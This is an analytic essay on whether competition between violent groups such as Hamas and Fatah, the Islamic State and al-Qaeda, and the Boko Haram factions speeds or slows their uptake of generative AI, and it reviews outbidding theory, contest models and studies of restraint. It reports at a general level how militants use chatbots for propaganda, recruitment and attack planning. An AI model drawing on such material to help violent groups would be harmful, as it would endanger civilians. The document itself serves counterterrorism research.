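# Rivalry among violent groups and the pace of AI adoption

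## What is being asked about rivalry and AI

Violent groups are non-state organisations that use violence for political, religious or criminal ends. Many share a cause or territory with another such group and compete with it for supporters. Since 2023, both sides in several of these rivalries have begun to use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It is unclear whether the rivalry is connected to this uptake. When one group starts using AI, for example to translate its statements into five languages or to review a failed raid, its rival can hurry to follow, hold back, or carry on as before.

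How rivals respond when one group starts using AI matters for forecasting. If they hurry to adopt it too, analysts can treat the first group's serious use as a warning and watch its rivals. If they hold back or take no notice, better predictors are the cost of the tools, which groups have a trained member, and how much pressure the security services are applying.

By late 2026 violent groups and their supporters were using AI mostly to make and translate propaganda, to recruit, and to gather information for attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as strengthening existing practices more than creating a new kind of terrorism. Former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria describe deeper use, with commanders getting advice on weapons and tactics from chatbots, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group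 Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, a summary of a field study by the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich.

### What violent groups compete for

Rivalry means competition between groups for the same recruits, money, territory or prestige, whether or not they fight each other. A government that hunts a group is its enemy but not its rival in this sense, because the two do not recruit the same people or tax the same villages on the same terms. Neo-Nazi and jihadist networks are not rivals either.

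Rival groups compete most obviously for recruits. When the leader of one Boko Haram faction died in 2021, the other faction stood to inherit his fighters, but many of them surrendered to the authorities or fought on by themselves, according to Crisis Group (2024), a conflict-research organisation. Donors can also choose between groups with similar aims, and a group that looks idle gives them a reason to send their money elsewhere. Groups compete for territory as well, because it brings taxes, food and somewhere to hide, and only one group can hold it at a time.

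Groups also compete for recognition by a parent movement, a less familiar prize. A local group that al-Qaeda or the Islamic State accepts as its branch gains a famous name, and sometimes money and trainers. When two factions want the same title, only one can have it. Prestige is the hardest of these prizes to measure. It includes credit for attacks and a reputation for piety or competence, and it helps a group gain the other prizes because recruits, donors and parent movements all prefer a group that seems to be winning. A group can pursue these prizes by carrying out attacks to win supporters away from a rival, which scholars call outbidding. It can also pursue them by using new technology.

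### The groups that recur

Hamas and Fatah are the two main Palestinian factions. Fatah, a secular nationalist movement that Yasser Arafat and others founded in the late 1950s, dominates the Palestinian Authority in the West Bank. Hamas is an Islamist movement founded in 1987. It beat Fatah in the 2006 parliamentary election and drove it out of the Gaza Strip the next year. Scholars drew much of the evidence for their first theories of rivalry and violence from the competition between the two.

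Osama bin Laden founded al-Qaeda in 1988, and the group carried out the September 11, 2001 attacks. The Islamic State, or IS, grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. Al-Qaeda's leaders disowned it in early 2014, and a few months later it proclaimed a caliphate, a state claiming authority over all Muslims, in parts of Iraq and Syria. It lost the last of that territory in 2019. Both movements now work through regional branches and through supporters who may never have met a member. The Islamic State's Afghanistan-Pakistan branch, ISKP, appeared in 2015 and has become one of its most active branches in planning attacks abroad. ISKP also fights the Taliban.

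Boko Haram began in 2002 as a sect in Nigeria that opposed Western education, and it turned to violence in 2009. According to Mapping Militants, a research project that profiles armed groups, it affiliated with the Islamic State in March 2015 and split in a leadership struggle in 2016. One faction became the Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP), and the other is known as JAS, after the initials of the movement's Arabic name. Crisis Group says the two are in conflict because they differ over how to govern and how to treat civilians, with JAS killing and robbing indiscriminately while the more bureaucratic ISWAP generally spares Muslims who are not fighting. A Hudson Institute paper attributes the movement's conduct since 2015 more to factional competition and survival than to any grand strategy of conquest.

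### Competing for an audience and fighting on the ground

Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State compete above all for a worldwide audience. After Israel and the United States began military operations against Iran on February 28, 2026, networks linked to both movements reacted through official outlets, encrypted messaging applications and supporters' social media accounts. *Online Jihadist Responses to the Iran War* (Celada, 2026) examines how each movement positioned itself. AI is attractive in such a contest because its effects are visible. It gives a group more languages, faster output and a more modern look. Each side can see what the other publishes the same day, then copy or mock it.

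A group's supporters may also object to how it uses AI. ICSVE, a research centre on violent extremism, describes Islamic State supporters who objected that AI-made newsreaders with recognisable faces were sinful. The producer obscured the faces in later videos, but some supporters still wanted the figures removed entirely.

JAS and ISWAP, by contrast, kill each other's fighters. A single clash in Borno State on November 9, 2025 left more than 200 dead, according to BISI's *200 Militants Killed in Clash*. A commander in such a war wants technology that saves fighters' lives or takes ground, even if nobody outside the group ever hears of it. Secrecy makes the technology more valuable, because a rival may not be able to copy what it has never seen. The rival learns of it from prisoners and defectors, or when it is used against them. Mockery probably matters less here too, since a method that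 wins a battle is useful whether or not anyone admires it.

Competition for an audience should produce quick, public and rather shallow uses of AI and expose a group to embarrassment, while battlefield rivalry should produce slower, better hidden uses. Most real cases mix the two. In September 2025 allAfrica's *Boko Haram's Resurgence Deepens Complex Security Crisis in Nigeria, Chad, Others* noted that JAS attacks had come to mirror ISWAP's rapid assaults, and that JAS, like ISWAP, now sends out well-edited pictures and videos of its raids. JAS seems to be copying ISWAP both in battle and in propaganda, though the methods are older than AI. The resemblance does not prove that rivalry caused the copying, because the two groups are halves of one movement and share veterans and habits.

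### Trying, endorsing, building in

Much public discussion of terrorists "using AI" runs together three things that different people do for different reasons.

A supporter, even one with no position in the group, needs only an account and a free evening to try an AI tool. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, terrorism researchers Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke date the earliest experiments by Islamic State supporters to around 2023, when some began adding AI-made images to their messages. They drew on the movement's own forums and channels.

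A group's official media endorse AI when they tell followers that it is useful or that religion permits it. ISKP became the first Islamic State branch to give such guidance, in the June 2025 issue of its magazine *Voice of Khorasan*.

The organisation builds the tool into its work by assigning people, paying for accounts and devices, and setting rules about who may use them. The former members whom Juelich interviewed said that both Boko Haram factions reached this stage. They described specialist units that put commanders' questions to AI systems and sent the answers back down, while ordinary fighters generally had no access.

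Adoption means that a group uses a technology repeatedly and commits people or money to it, as opposed to trying it once. A thousand supporters posting AI images do not amount to adoption by the group they admire, and neither does a magazine article, though both may lead to it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology or tactic from one group to others over time. It can happen without rivalry, because groups also learn from allies, hired experts, the news and even enemies.

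Broekaert and Clarke find that Islamic State supporters usually experiment with AI first and official outlets endorse it later, but this order is not fixed. CSIS cites reports that ISKP has run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023, two years before its magazine gave readers any guidance on AI. Former ISWAP members likewise told Juelich that foreign trainers had come to their camps between 2023 and 2025. Someone who judged the Islamic State by its official publications would have thought it slow to adopt AI when at least two of its branches were already training their members.

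Each stage of adoption carries a different risk. A supporter who makes a clumsy video risks losing a social media account. An editor who rules on a religious question risks being wrong in front of the whole movement. A commander who relies on a chatbot puts fighters and security at risk, but can stop without telling anyone. A group with active supporters and cautious clerics will therefore try AI early but take longer to endorse it. One with a small following and a good trainer may build AI into its operations while saying nothing about it on its public channels.

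Whether al-Qaeda or the Islamic State ranks as the earlier adopter of AI depends on which publications one counts. Sara Harmouch, a counterterrorism researcher writing in Asia Times, describes al-Qaeda as the more patient of the two movements and careful in vetting its messages. Yet the Al-Malahem Electronic Army, an al-Qaeda-linked outlet, published a guide to chatbots in 2024, a year before the article in ISKP's magazine. If unofficial outlets count, the Islamic State's side was ahead by about a year, because an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely in August 2023.

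Differences in visibility also distort the record. Supporters experiment with AI in public, and researchers find the results within days. Evidence that a group has integrated AI comes from interviews, court files and seized laptops, often years afterwards. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that the former Boko Haram members she met in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 said they had begun using AI years before. Lists of "early adopters" drawn from online monitoring will therefore favour groups with a large media following.

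### Two hypotheses and how to tell them apart

One view is that rivalry speeds adoption, which it could do in three ways. The simplest is imitation, where a group sees a method work for its rival and adopts it. A group may also move first because it wants to stand out. Or it may fear falling behind and invest before it has any proof that the tool is worth having. Broekaert and Clarke quote an earlier report's warning that groups which do not innovate may "fail to attract resources, recruits and supporters".

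The other view is that rivalry makes groups more cautious about adopting AI. New methods often fail, and rivals are best placed to benefit when they do. CSIS gives the example of a new type of bomb that does not explode, which wastes scarce time and resources and embarrasses the group. A rival that shares a group's religious language can also attack its legitimacy by accusing it of ignorance or sin. The nearest thing to a direct observation is the ISKP article of June 2025, which called the use of AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim. ISKP's media arm soon retracted that label as a mistake. Some researchers attribute the retraction to ridicule from other jihadist groups, an explanation for which Broekaert and Clarke cite a BBC World Service programme. If the explanation is right, ridicule led ISKP to change only its doctrine. The practical advice stayed in circulation, and the next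 issue carried another bulletin on AI.

Both could be true at once, with rivalry leading supporters to adopt AI faster while making editors more careful. Rivalry could also make no difference. The table lists what we would expect to see in each case.

| What to look at | Rivalry speeds adoption | Rivalry disciplines adoption | Rivalry matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, once a rival's use of AI is known | The group takes up a similar use soon after, and sooner than comparable groups without a close rival | The group waits longer than comparable groups, or keeps to uses it can hide or defend | Dates follow product launches, prices and the arrival of trainers |
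| Response to a rival's public failure with AI | The group tries anyway, hoping to do better | The group mocks the rival and stays away | Plans do not change |
| Reasons that members give in interviews or internal documents | They name the rival's progress | They name the fear of scandal or ridicule | They name convenience, cost or a helpful contact |

The row on timing is the easiest to fill in but also the easiest to misread, because two rivals that both start using AI in 2023 may simply be responding to the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in Fortune (2025), said it had been obvious since then that extremists and criminals would be as fascinated by the technology as everyone else. Sympathisers of al-Qaeda and of the Islamic State, for example, both took up voice cloning in 2023, but GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, places this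 after a wider craze for cloned celebrities and politicians. Supporters on both sides could have picked up the habit from TikTok rather than in response to each other.

A fair test would compare adoption rates between groups with a close rival and groups with similar money and skill but no close rival. The adoption rate is the chance that a group not yet using AI will start in a given month or year. There are few groups to compare, and the dates when they started using AI are often guesses. The groups with the fiercest rivals also tend to be fighting large wars, which gives them a reason to want better tools whoever the enemy is.

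Boko Haram shows how hard it is to tell whether rivalry drives AI adoption. Both factions built AI units, which a race between them would explain. But former members said the two were trained through different jihadist contacts, so separate trainers working in the same region would also explain it. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing which faction started first and whether the other looked for a trainer only after learning of this.

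## How competition for support can raise or lower violence

Political scientists were studying how rival groups respond to each other's attacks long before anyone asked how they respond to each other's use of AI. More competition can raise or lower violence, though readers often take the field's main theory, outbidding, to mean that it raises violence. The same reasoning applies to anything else rivals put effort into, including new technology.

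### The outbidding argument

The political scientist Mia Bloom proposed the theory in 2004 to explain the suicide bombings of Hamas and Fatah. Kydd and Walter stated it more generally in *The Strategies of Terrorism* in 2006.

The argument starts with two or more organisations that claim to lead the same side and a public that cannot tell which of them would defend its interests. People worry about two types, which Kydd and Walter call zealots and sellouts. Those who back zealots get a strong champion but may end up losing a confrontation. Those who back sellouts get peace on worse terms than further fighting might have won. If people knew what each group wanted, they would support the one closest to their own wishes and would learn nothing new from an attack.

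Potential supporters do not know how resolved or capable a group is, but they can learn about both from its attacks. A group loses money, members and safety by attacking, and one that planned to settle for little would be reluctant to do so. An attack is therefore evidence of resolve. It is also evidence of capacity, because it requires people and planning.

Support then moves towards the group that attacked. People may reward the more militant group even when they are not very militant themselves. A hard-line negotiator turns down offers that the public would accept, which may force the other side to improve them. The enemy may also be unwilling to compromise on any terms, in which case it is better to have a fighter in charge. Finally, leaders may soften in office to keep the income and power it gives them, and people who expect this may choose someone more hard-line than themselves.

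When one group's attacks draw supporters away from a rival, the rival attacks too. The attacks need not be meant to win anything from the enemy, which plays little part in this exchange. The theory therefore appeals to scholars trying to explain campaigns that continue for years without visible results.

Kydd and Walter expect outbidding mainly where several groups compete for the support of the same part of the population. In Peru, several leftist groups were seeking to represent the poor and the indigenous population when the military handed power to an elected government in 1980. Shining Path took up arms, which set it apart from the groups that chose elections. It also ran an assassination campaign to weaken rival leftists and frighten their followers.

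Any of these steps can fail. People may already know what each group stands for, not know who carried out an attack, or be disgusted by it. The rival may also lack the means to respond. Simple algebra shows what happens in these cases.

### A contest between two groups

Suppose two groups compete for a prize worth V, which could be recruits, donations or prestige. They put in efforts x₁ and x₂, which one can think of as numbers of attacks. Group 1 wins the share x₁/(x₁ + x₂) of the prize and group 2 wins the rest. Each unit of effort costs c₁ for group 1 and c₂ for group 2, so group 1 ends up with

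V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁

A group should add effort until the last unit brings in just what it costs. For group 1 the last unit brings in V × x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², which must therefore equal c₁. The same condition holds for group 2 with the numbers swapped, and solving the two together gives

x₁ = V × c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² and x₂ = V × c₁/(c₁ + c₂)²

If the prize is worth V = 100 and each unit of effort costs either group 1, each group makes an effort of 25 and wins half the prize. Subtracting the cost of effort leaves each group with 25, so together they use up half the prize's value fighting over it.

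If group 2's cost rises to 3, the rivals become unequal, and this discourages both. Group 1's effort falls to 18.75 and group 2's to 6.25, so the total drops from 50 to 25. Group 2 does less because each unit of effort costs it more. Group 1 does less because it faces so little resistance that 18.75 is enough to win three quarters of the prize.

With group 1's cost fixed at 1, its best effort first rises and then falls as its rival's effort grows. If the rival's effort is 4, group 1 does best with 16. If the rival's effort is 25, group 1's best effort is also 25, but at 64 it falls back to 16, and at 100 group 1 does best to give up. A group that is ahead responds to more effort from its rival by increasing its own, which scholars call the encouragement effect. A group that has fallen behind eases off, which they call the discouragement effect. Michael Gibilisco, a political scientist quoted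 in an article from Caltech, compares the two effects to running with a friend. If the friend is a little faster, you speed up. If the friend is far better, you let them go, and without you beside them they may slow down too.

The formula also gives a first idea of how a new tool affects a rivalry. Suppose two equal groups each have a cost of 1, and one finds a tool that halves its cost, as machine translation might do for propaganda. Its effort rises from 25 to 44.4, and its rival's falls to 22.2. After costs, the group with the tool keeps 44.4, up from 25, and its rival keeps 11.1. If the rival also adopts the tool, both go back to keeping 25, but each makes twice the effort it did at the start. The rival therefore gains about 14 by following, less than the 19 or so that the first group gained by moving first. I have left out the price of getting the tool, the chance that it fails and the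 reaction of the audience, and any of these could reverse the result.

### More groups, and less from each

With n equal groups and a cost of 1, each group exerts effort of (n − 1)V/n². The table shows the results for V = 100.

| Groups in the contest | Effort of each group | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 25 | 50 |
| Two groups, one with three times the cost | 18.75 and 6.25 | 25 |
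| Three equal groups | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| Four equal groups | 18.75 | 75 |

A new group raises total violence, while each older group commits less. Conrad and Spaniel (2021) reach the same conclusion from a contest model of this type in *A Formal Model of Outbidding*, a chapter of their book *Militant Competition*. They describe outbidding as a collective effect to look for in total violence, not in any single group's record.

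In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Conrad and Spaniel treat violence as advertising that keeps a group in the news and persuades volunteers that it is active. As more groups advertise, each further attack attracts less notice, so the established groups cut back, though by less than the newcomer adds. They suggest that al-Qaeda may have reduced its attacks when the Islamic State rose. If so, someone who counted only al-Qaeda's attacks would conclude that competition had lowered violence, even though attacks by all groups combined had increased.

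In the formula, a group with no rival wins the whole prize with almost no effort. But Conrad and Spaniel argue in their book that such a group can be extremely violent to keep new rivals from forming, possibly more violent than several competing groups together. They think this motive, which the formula leaves out, partly explains ISKP's run of attacks after the Taliban took power in 2021. The Taliban had become the government, and ISKP seemed to want to be the only insurgent group.

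Governments also respond to competition among violent groups. Conrad and Spaniel (2021), in *Outbidding as Deterrence*, consider a state that can reduce the grievances from which groups recruit. The more groups there are, the more competitive violence the state expects, and the more reason it has to reduce those grievances. The groups then compete for fewer potential supporters, so total violence can fall as the number of groups rises.

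The best test of the basic prediction comes from Balochistan, a province of Pakistan with several separatist groups. Comparing the number of groups with the level of violence is normally a poor test, because groups gather where states are weak or money is easy to raise, and violence itself destroys some groups and attracts others. Gassebner, Schaudt and Wong (2022), in *Armed Groups*, studied a split whose timing was unrelated to the war. Two brothers were quarrelling over the leadership of the Baloch Liberation Army when their father, who had held it together, died of a brain haemorrhage in June 2014. The younger brother's faction then broke away as the United Baloch Army. Gassebner and colleagues compared districts where the original group had been more and less active, before and after the split. They found that one additional group raised the number of violent incidents by 50 to 80 percent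 and the number of people killed or wounded by 50 to 100 percent.

This supports the prediction about totals, and the increase is surprisingly large, since even going from two groups to three adds only a third in the worked contest. The evidence gives less support to the prediction that each group does less. The Baloch Liberation Army had lost people and equipment and moved to cheaper kinds of attack, but the number of people it killed did not fall. The two groups had similar aims, targets and supporters, so neither had much reason to feel outclassed. A contest should encourage both sides most when they are matched like this, and the result might differ in a province with one dominant group.

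### Hamas and Fatah, 1994 to 2018

In *Tug of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025) returned to the rivalry that Bloom had devised the theory to explain. They modeled two groups that care about popularity and attack partly to gain it, rather than looking for a correlation between competition and attacks. They fitted the model to 25 years of data and used it to estimate what each group would have done without the other.

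A single monthly score, s, tracks this tug of war by measuring the popularity of Fatah relative to Hamas, with higher values favouring Fatah. It is based on every published survey from two Palestinian polling organisations between 1994 and 2018, which covered roughly 1,200 to 1,300 adults each on average. The surveys asked which group people trusted most, which party they supported and how they would vote, and a statistical method estimated the one underlying score that best accounts for the movement in all the answers. The score peaked at about 12.5 in January 1996, during the Oslo peace process, and reached its lowest point, about −10.9, in August 2006, after Hamas won the parliamentary election. One point on the scale corresponds to about 0.9 percentage points in Fatah's lead on trust and 2 percentage points in its lead on voting intention.

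The attack data come from the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of incidents, and show whether each group carried out any attack in each of the 300 months. Hamas averaged about 1.5 attacks a month and Fatah fewer than one.

In the model each group decides every month whether to attack. Its payoff for the month is

(value of popularity × s) + (cost of attacking, if it attacks) + a random shock

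The shock represents temporary circumstances that make an attack easier or harder that month, and only the group itself knows it. Outbidding requires the value of popularity to be positive for Fatah and negative for Hamas, which gains when s falls. It also requires that attacking, in itself, leave a group worse off. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco did not impose these signs, so their estimates could have come out the other way.

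Attacks also move the score. With the estimates reported in *Tug of War* filled in, next month's expected score is

1.00 × s − 0.02, plus (0.01 × s − 0.21) if Hamas attacked, plus (0.03 × s + 1.12) if Fatah attacked

and random noise is added on top. The 1.00 means that popularity carries over from one month to the next almost in full, so ground that a group gains stays gained until something moves the score again. This gives a patient group a reason to pay for an attack now. The model makes both groups very patient, with a discount factor of 0.999 a month, at which a benefit ten years away keeps almost nine tenths of its value. Each group also takes into account how likely its rival is to attack at every level of popularity, and in equilibrium those expectations are correct.

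A month with attacks by Hamas raised its relative popularity by 0.11 to 0.28 points in the following month, while a month with attacks by Fatah raised Fatah's by 0.87 to 1.4 points. The difference remained after controls for unemployment, the Second Intifada (the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000), Israeli elections and Palestinian deaths. A check that used extreme rainfall as an outside influence on attacks gave similar results. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that people expected violence from Hamas and learned little from it, but were surprised by attacks from Fatah, which had a reputation for corruption or for being more willing to make peace. They present this as a conjecture because their model does not represent how individual Palestinians form opinions.

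Fatah's attacks did more to raise its popularity, but Hamas had more reason to attack. The estimated cost of attacking, in the model's units, is 0.95 for Hamas and 2.46 for Fatah. Hamas also places a far higher value on each point of popularity, 0.0071 a month against 0.0005. An attack by Hamas moves the score by about 0.21, which is worth some 0.0015 in every later month. Over the long horizon the model assumes, this adds up to about 1.5, more than the cost of the attack. The same rough calculation for Fatah, ignoring any reply by the rival, gives about 0.6, well below its cost. Fatah therefore attacks mostly in months when the random shock makes attacking unusually attractive. In the fitted model, Hamas attacks in 42 percent of months on average and Fatah in 11 percent.

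The whole theory depends on the value groups place on popularity, which is also the least certain estimate. For both groups, the estimate is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero once uncertainty from the first stage of the estimation is included. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco can reject the hypothesis that the value is zero for both groups at once, but the exact values remain uncertain.

### What each group did because of the other

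Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco measured the effect of rivalry by comparing the probability that a group attacks in the fitted model with the probability that it would attack if it expected its rival never to do so. The table shows the average monthly difference, in percentage points. A positive number means the rival's violence led the group to attack more.

| Period | Effect of Fatah's violence on Hamas | Effect of Hamas's violence on Fatah |
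|---|---|---|
| January 1994 to September 2000 (Oslo years) | −1 | +0.5 |
| October 2000 to January 2006 (Second Intifada) | +18 | +3 |
| February 2006 to December 2018 | +15 | +4 |

Over the whole period, violence by Hamas made Fatah 34 percent more violent than it would otherwise have been. This is the encouragement effect, though Fatah's violence started from a low base. In the Oslo years, Hamas was about 4 percent less violent because of Fatah. Fatah led Hamas by around thirty percentage points in many polls at the time, and its attacks moved opinion more than Hamas's did, so Hamas had little to gain from trying to catch up.

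The discouragement effect is small. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimate that it amounts to two or three fewer months with Hamas attacks over nearly seven years. Once the popularity gap closed, Fatah had a much larger effect in the other direction, encouraging Hamas attacks. The discouragement effect matters mainly because it appeared at all in the case that gave rise to the theory, and did so when one side was far ahead.

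They also asked what would happen if one group became slightly better at winning support through attacks. If Hamas's attacks became 1 percent more effective, Hamas would attack about 2 percent more often and Fatah about 1 percent more often. If Fatah's became 1 percent more effective, both groups would attack about 2 percent less often. The simple contest behaves in the same way when costs are equal but one group's attacks are more persuasive. If they are three times as persuasive as the other group's, each group's effort is 18.75. If they are four times as persuasive, each group's effort falls to 16. If the less persuasive group improves until the ratio is two to one, each group's effort rises to 22.2.

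Raising the cost of attacks can therefore increase violence. In the fitted model, averaged over all levels of popularity, Hamas, Fatah or both attack in 43 percent of months. A modest increase in Hamas's costs lowers this to 40 percent, but the same increase for Fatah raises it to 51 percent because Hamas takes advantage of a weaker rival. Raising both groups' costs together leaves it at 43 percent.

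Two comparisons support the outbidding model. It fits much better than a version in which neither group competes for popularity. That version removes both the effect of attacks on opinion and the groups' interest in opinion, so rejecting it does not show that both belong in the model. The more interesting comparison is with a tit-for-tat model, in which a group gets an extra benefit from attacking after its rival has attacked. The outbidding model did better in 182 of the 300 months, more than would be likely by chance. But these are only two alternatives, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco call their choice of alternatives ad hoc.

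The model does a poor job of explaining a group of Hamas attacks in the mid-1990s, when Hamas was close to its lowest popularity and, under the model, had little reason to attack. An older explanation is that Hamas was trying to wreck the peace talks, a motive the model leaves out. These attacks weaken the finding that Fatah discouraged Hamas from attacking, since Hamas attacked more than the model can account for in the years when Fatah was supposedly holding it back.

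The model includes only two groups, although others, such as Palestinian Islamic Jihad, also attacked Israelis in this period. In the contest formula, adding a third group changes every group's effort. The data contain no Fatah attacks after 2009, so the effect of Fatah's violence on Hamas in the later years depends on what Hamas is assumed to have feared from Fatah rather than on actual attacks. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco report that dropping the later years hardly changes their estimates.

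The model also leaves out Israel, because outbidding theories treat the government as a bystander and monthly data on its actions against each group are scarce. Israeli retaliation enters only as part of the fixed cost of an attack. If Israel cracked down on a group just when it was most likely to attack, the data would make the group look less interested in popularity than it was, which might be one reason for the weak estimate. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2021) use a two-stage game in which a government's offensive and defensive measures change how two rival groups compete, but they do not fit it to a long monthly record like this one.

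### Why studies across many countries disagree

Before this work, researchers usually tested outbidding by comparing many countries over many years. Using a proxy for competition, most often the number of groups, they checked whether violence was higher where competition was stronger. According to Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, Michael Findley and Joseph Young found no relationship, and several others found a positive one. Polo and Welsh (2024), in *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint*, found a negative one for groups that attack each other.

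Reviewers classify these studies differently. Gassebner and colleagues list Findley and Young among the papers that report a positive correlation. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco count a 2010 study by Erica Chenoweth as positive, while Conrad and Greene list it among tests that gave the theory limited support. *Local alliances and rivalries shape near-repeat terror activity* (2019), a study of attack sequences by al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and insurgents, notes that other authors had found little support for outbidding outside Israel.

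Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Conrad and Greene argue that most tests count the amount of violence, but that competition should have a clearer effect on the kind of violence groups choose. Researchers also differ over whether to track each group's violence or the total. In the contest formula, these move in opposite directions when a group joins. The number of groups is also a doubtful measure of competition, because four groups may compete less than two evenly matched ones if one of the four has nearly all the supporters.

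The number of groups and the amount of violence can also rise together without competition, because widespread anger leads more people to form groups and more to commit violence. Conrad and Spaniel looked for a pattern that anger alone would not produce. In their model, extra groups add less violence where the government is good at stopping recruitment, because there are fewer recruits to compete for. They contrast Northern Ireland, where police informants cut into recruitment, with Algeria in the 1990s, where the state failed to stop it. In data from many countries, more groups went with more attacks, and the increase was smaller where the state could enforce its rules easily, as the model predicted. This is better evidence of competition than the correlation alone, though such states may also differ in other ways that keep violence down.

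Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco go further and say that correlations of this sort cannot refute outbidding, because competition can encourage or discourage violence and the two effects may cancel out across a mixed set of conflicts. In their model, when both groups' attack costs rise together, the overall rate of attacks does not change. A researcher who knew only the costs and the attacks would conclude that competition had no effect, even though it drives the groups' behaviour in the model.

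### What would count against the theory

If that defence is right, and positive, negative and null correlations are all compatible with outbidding, then none of them supports it, and the earlier studies that found more violence with more groups are no longer evidence for it. Gibilisco accepts that the theory can appear to explain anything, and gives this as the reason for building a model that can be tested in other ways.

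Researchers disagree partly because they define outbidding differently. The 2019 study of attack sequences defines it as competitive escalation, so a group that attacks less because of its rival is evidence against the theory. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco define it as the use of costly violence to gain popularity relative to a rival, which leaves open whether competition makes groups more violent. Their definition is more useful for asking why groups behave as they do, but it gives up the simple prediction that made the theory attractive, that competition increases violence.

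The most direct test of outbidding is polling data. Outbidding would be a poor explanation of a group's attacks if the group regularly lost support after them, or if they had no connection with its popularity. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco could have found either pattern but did not, although their evidence against the second is shaky. A rival model that fit the data better would also count against outbidding. The obvious one to try is a model of attempts to spoil peace talks, fitted to the same 300 months.

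Violence can win a group support only if people know who was responsible. The 2019 study notes the frequent objection that if groups attacked to win local support, fewer attacks would have unknown perpetrators. Some groups may stay silent because an attack went wrong or killed the wrong people, which is consistent with outbidding, the use of violence to compete for support. It would be much harder to explain why a group competing for supporters regularly left its successful attacks unclaimed.

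The most demanding test would be a prediction made in advance. Researchers would measure how far apart two rivals are in popularity and how well their attacks win support, state which should become more violent and which less, and then see whether they did. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest Northern Ireland, Colombia and Sri Lanka as further cases for their method, and say that the main obstacle is the lack of long-running polls. JAS and ISWAP also lack such polls. An analyst could instead use defections or the number of villages each faction taxes, but both sides have reasons to exaggerate these counts.

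## Why some groups answer a rival with restraint

Many supporters approve of some attacks but not others, whereas in the contest formula every attack wins a group more support. Someone may cheer an ambush on an army patrol but be appalled by a bomb in a market, so a group with a brutal rival can try to win that person over by not bombing markets. Restraint here means limiting violence to look like the better choice. Unlike the discouragement effect, it does not depend on a group falling behind, and a restrained group may fight as hard as ever while avoiding some targets.

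### Room for a less brutal group

In 2023, Mark Berlin and Stephen Rangazas, political scientists at George Washington University, argued that violent groups can compete through restraint. They took the idea from the economics of firms, where a company with a strong competitor may earn more by offering something different than by offering something similar. How well restraint works for a violent group depends on how much its potential supporters disagree about harming civilians.

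A made-up example shows why restraint can attract more supporters. Suppose potential supporters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100 according to how much violence against civilians they will accept, and each backs the nearest group within 25 points of their own view. A brutal group at 80 can then attract people from 55 upwards. A second group that also settles at 80 would get half of those people, or 22.5 percent of the total. At 30 it would get everyone between 5 and 55, or 50 percent.

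Now suppose that all potential supporters hold views between 70 and 90. A group at 30 attracts nobody, and the second group does best to join its rival at 80. The two then offer the same thing and can stand out only by attacking more often, which is outbidding. Berlin and Rangazas explain the Palestinian suicide bombings this way, arguing that most of the armed groups there were competing for the narrow part of public opinion that wanted more violence.

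Public opinion can also change. If the leading group's brutality disgusts people, it becomes easier for a more restrained group to form. If peace talks collapse or the government cracks down, people may come to accept more violence, which helps a more brutal newcomer emerge. An established group that already shows restraint then has to publicise how it differs from the newcomer to keep its supporters. Berlin and Rangazas think groups find it hard to switch approaches, because a brutal group has recruited people who wanted brutality, and a single massacre by a local commander can ruin a reputation for restraint. They expect that where nearly everyone favours extreme violence, even a group inclined to restraint will escalate or struggle to survive.

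Restraint wins support only if people hear about it. A group can announce whom it will not attack, apologise for mistakes, deny involvement in a bombing or condemn a rival's attacks. Ansaru, a faction that left Boko Haram in 2012, handed out flyers calling itself the more humane alternative to Boko Haram. Groups trying to outbid their rivals should instead rush to claim every attack, so what a group says after a massacre helps show whether it is pursuing restraint or outbidding.

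### Algeria and Yemen

Berlin and Rangazas looked for restraint among jihadist groups because many scholars expect those groups to respond to competition with more violence. They studied two rivalries using the groups' own Arabic statements, newspapers and videos, along with attack records from ACLED, a database of conflict events.

The first was in Algeria, where civil war followed the army's cancellation of elections in January 1992. The Armed Islamic Group (GIA, from its French initials) came to treat anyone who did not support it as an enemy of Islam, and it massacred villagers, especially in 1997. A rival Islamist army that had attacked only official targets declared a ceasefire that October. Algerians who still wanted to fight the government but hated the massacres then had no group to support. Several GIA field commanders broke away and formed the Salafist Group for Preaching and Combat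 (GSPC), usually dated to 1998.

The GSPC wanted an Islamic state as much as the GIA did and ruled out any truce with the government. Its charter and early statements promised to avoid civilian casualties, and a notice it posted in Algiers condemned the GIA for shedding innocent blood. The GSPC denied responsibility for the bombings of a bus station in 2001 and a market in 2002.

In Yemen, the more restrained group was the older one, al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP). When AQAP held territory in 2011 and 2012, it alienated people by crucifying alleged spies and cutting off the hands of suspected thieves. In a captured document, its leader advised his allies to be lenient with the local population. In November 2014 the Islamic State announced a Yemeni branch, and some AQAP members defected to it. The following March the new branch bombed mosques in the capital, Sanaa, killing or injuring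 nearly 500 people. AQAP denied any part in the bombings and cited al-Qaeda's guidelines against attacking mosques and markets. It also rejected filmed beheadings, and it apologised and offered compensation when its attacks on the army killed civilians.

| ACLED records | GIA, Algeria | GSPC, Algeria | Islamic State, Yemen | AQAP, Yemen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1997–2004 | 1997–2004 | January 2015–March 2021 | January 2015–March 2021 |
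| All attacks | 453 | 235 | 297 | 921 |
| Attacks on civilians | 356 (79%) | 41 (17%) | 40 (13%) | 94 (10%) |
| Civilians killed | 6,142 | 105 | 316 | 136 |
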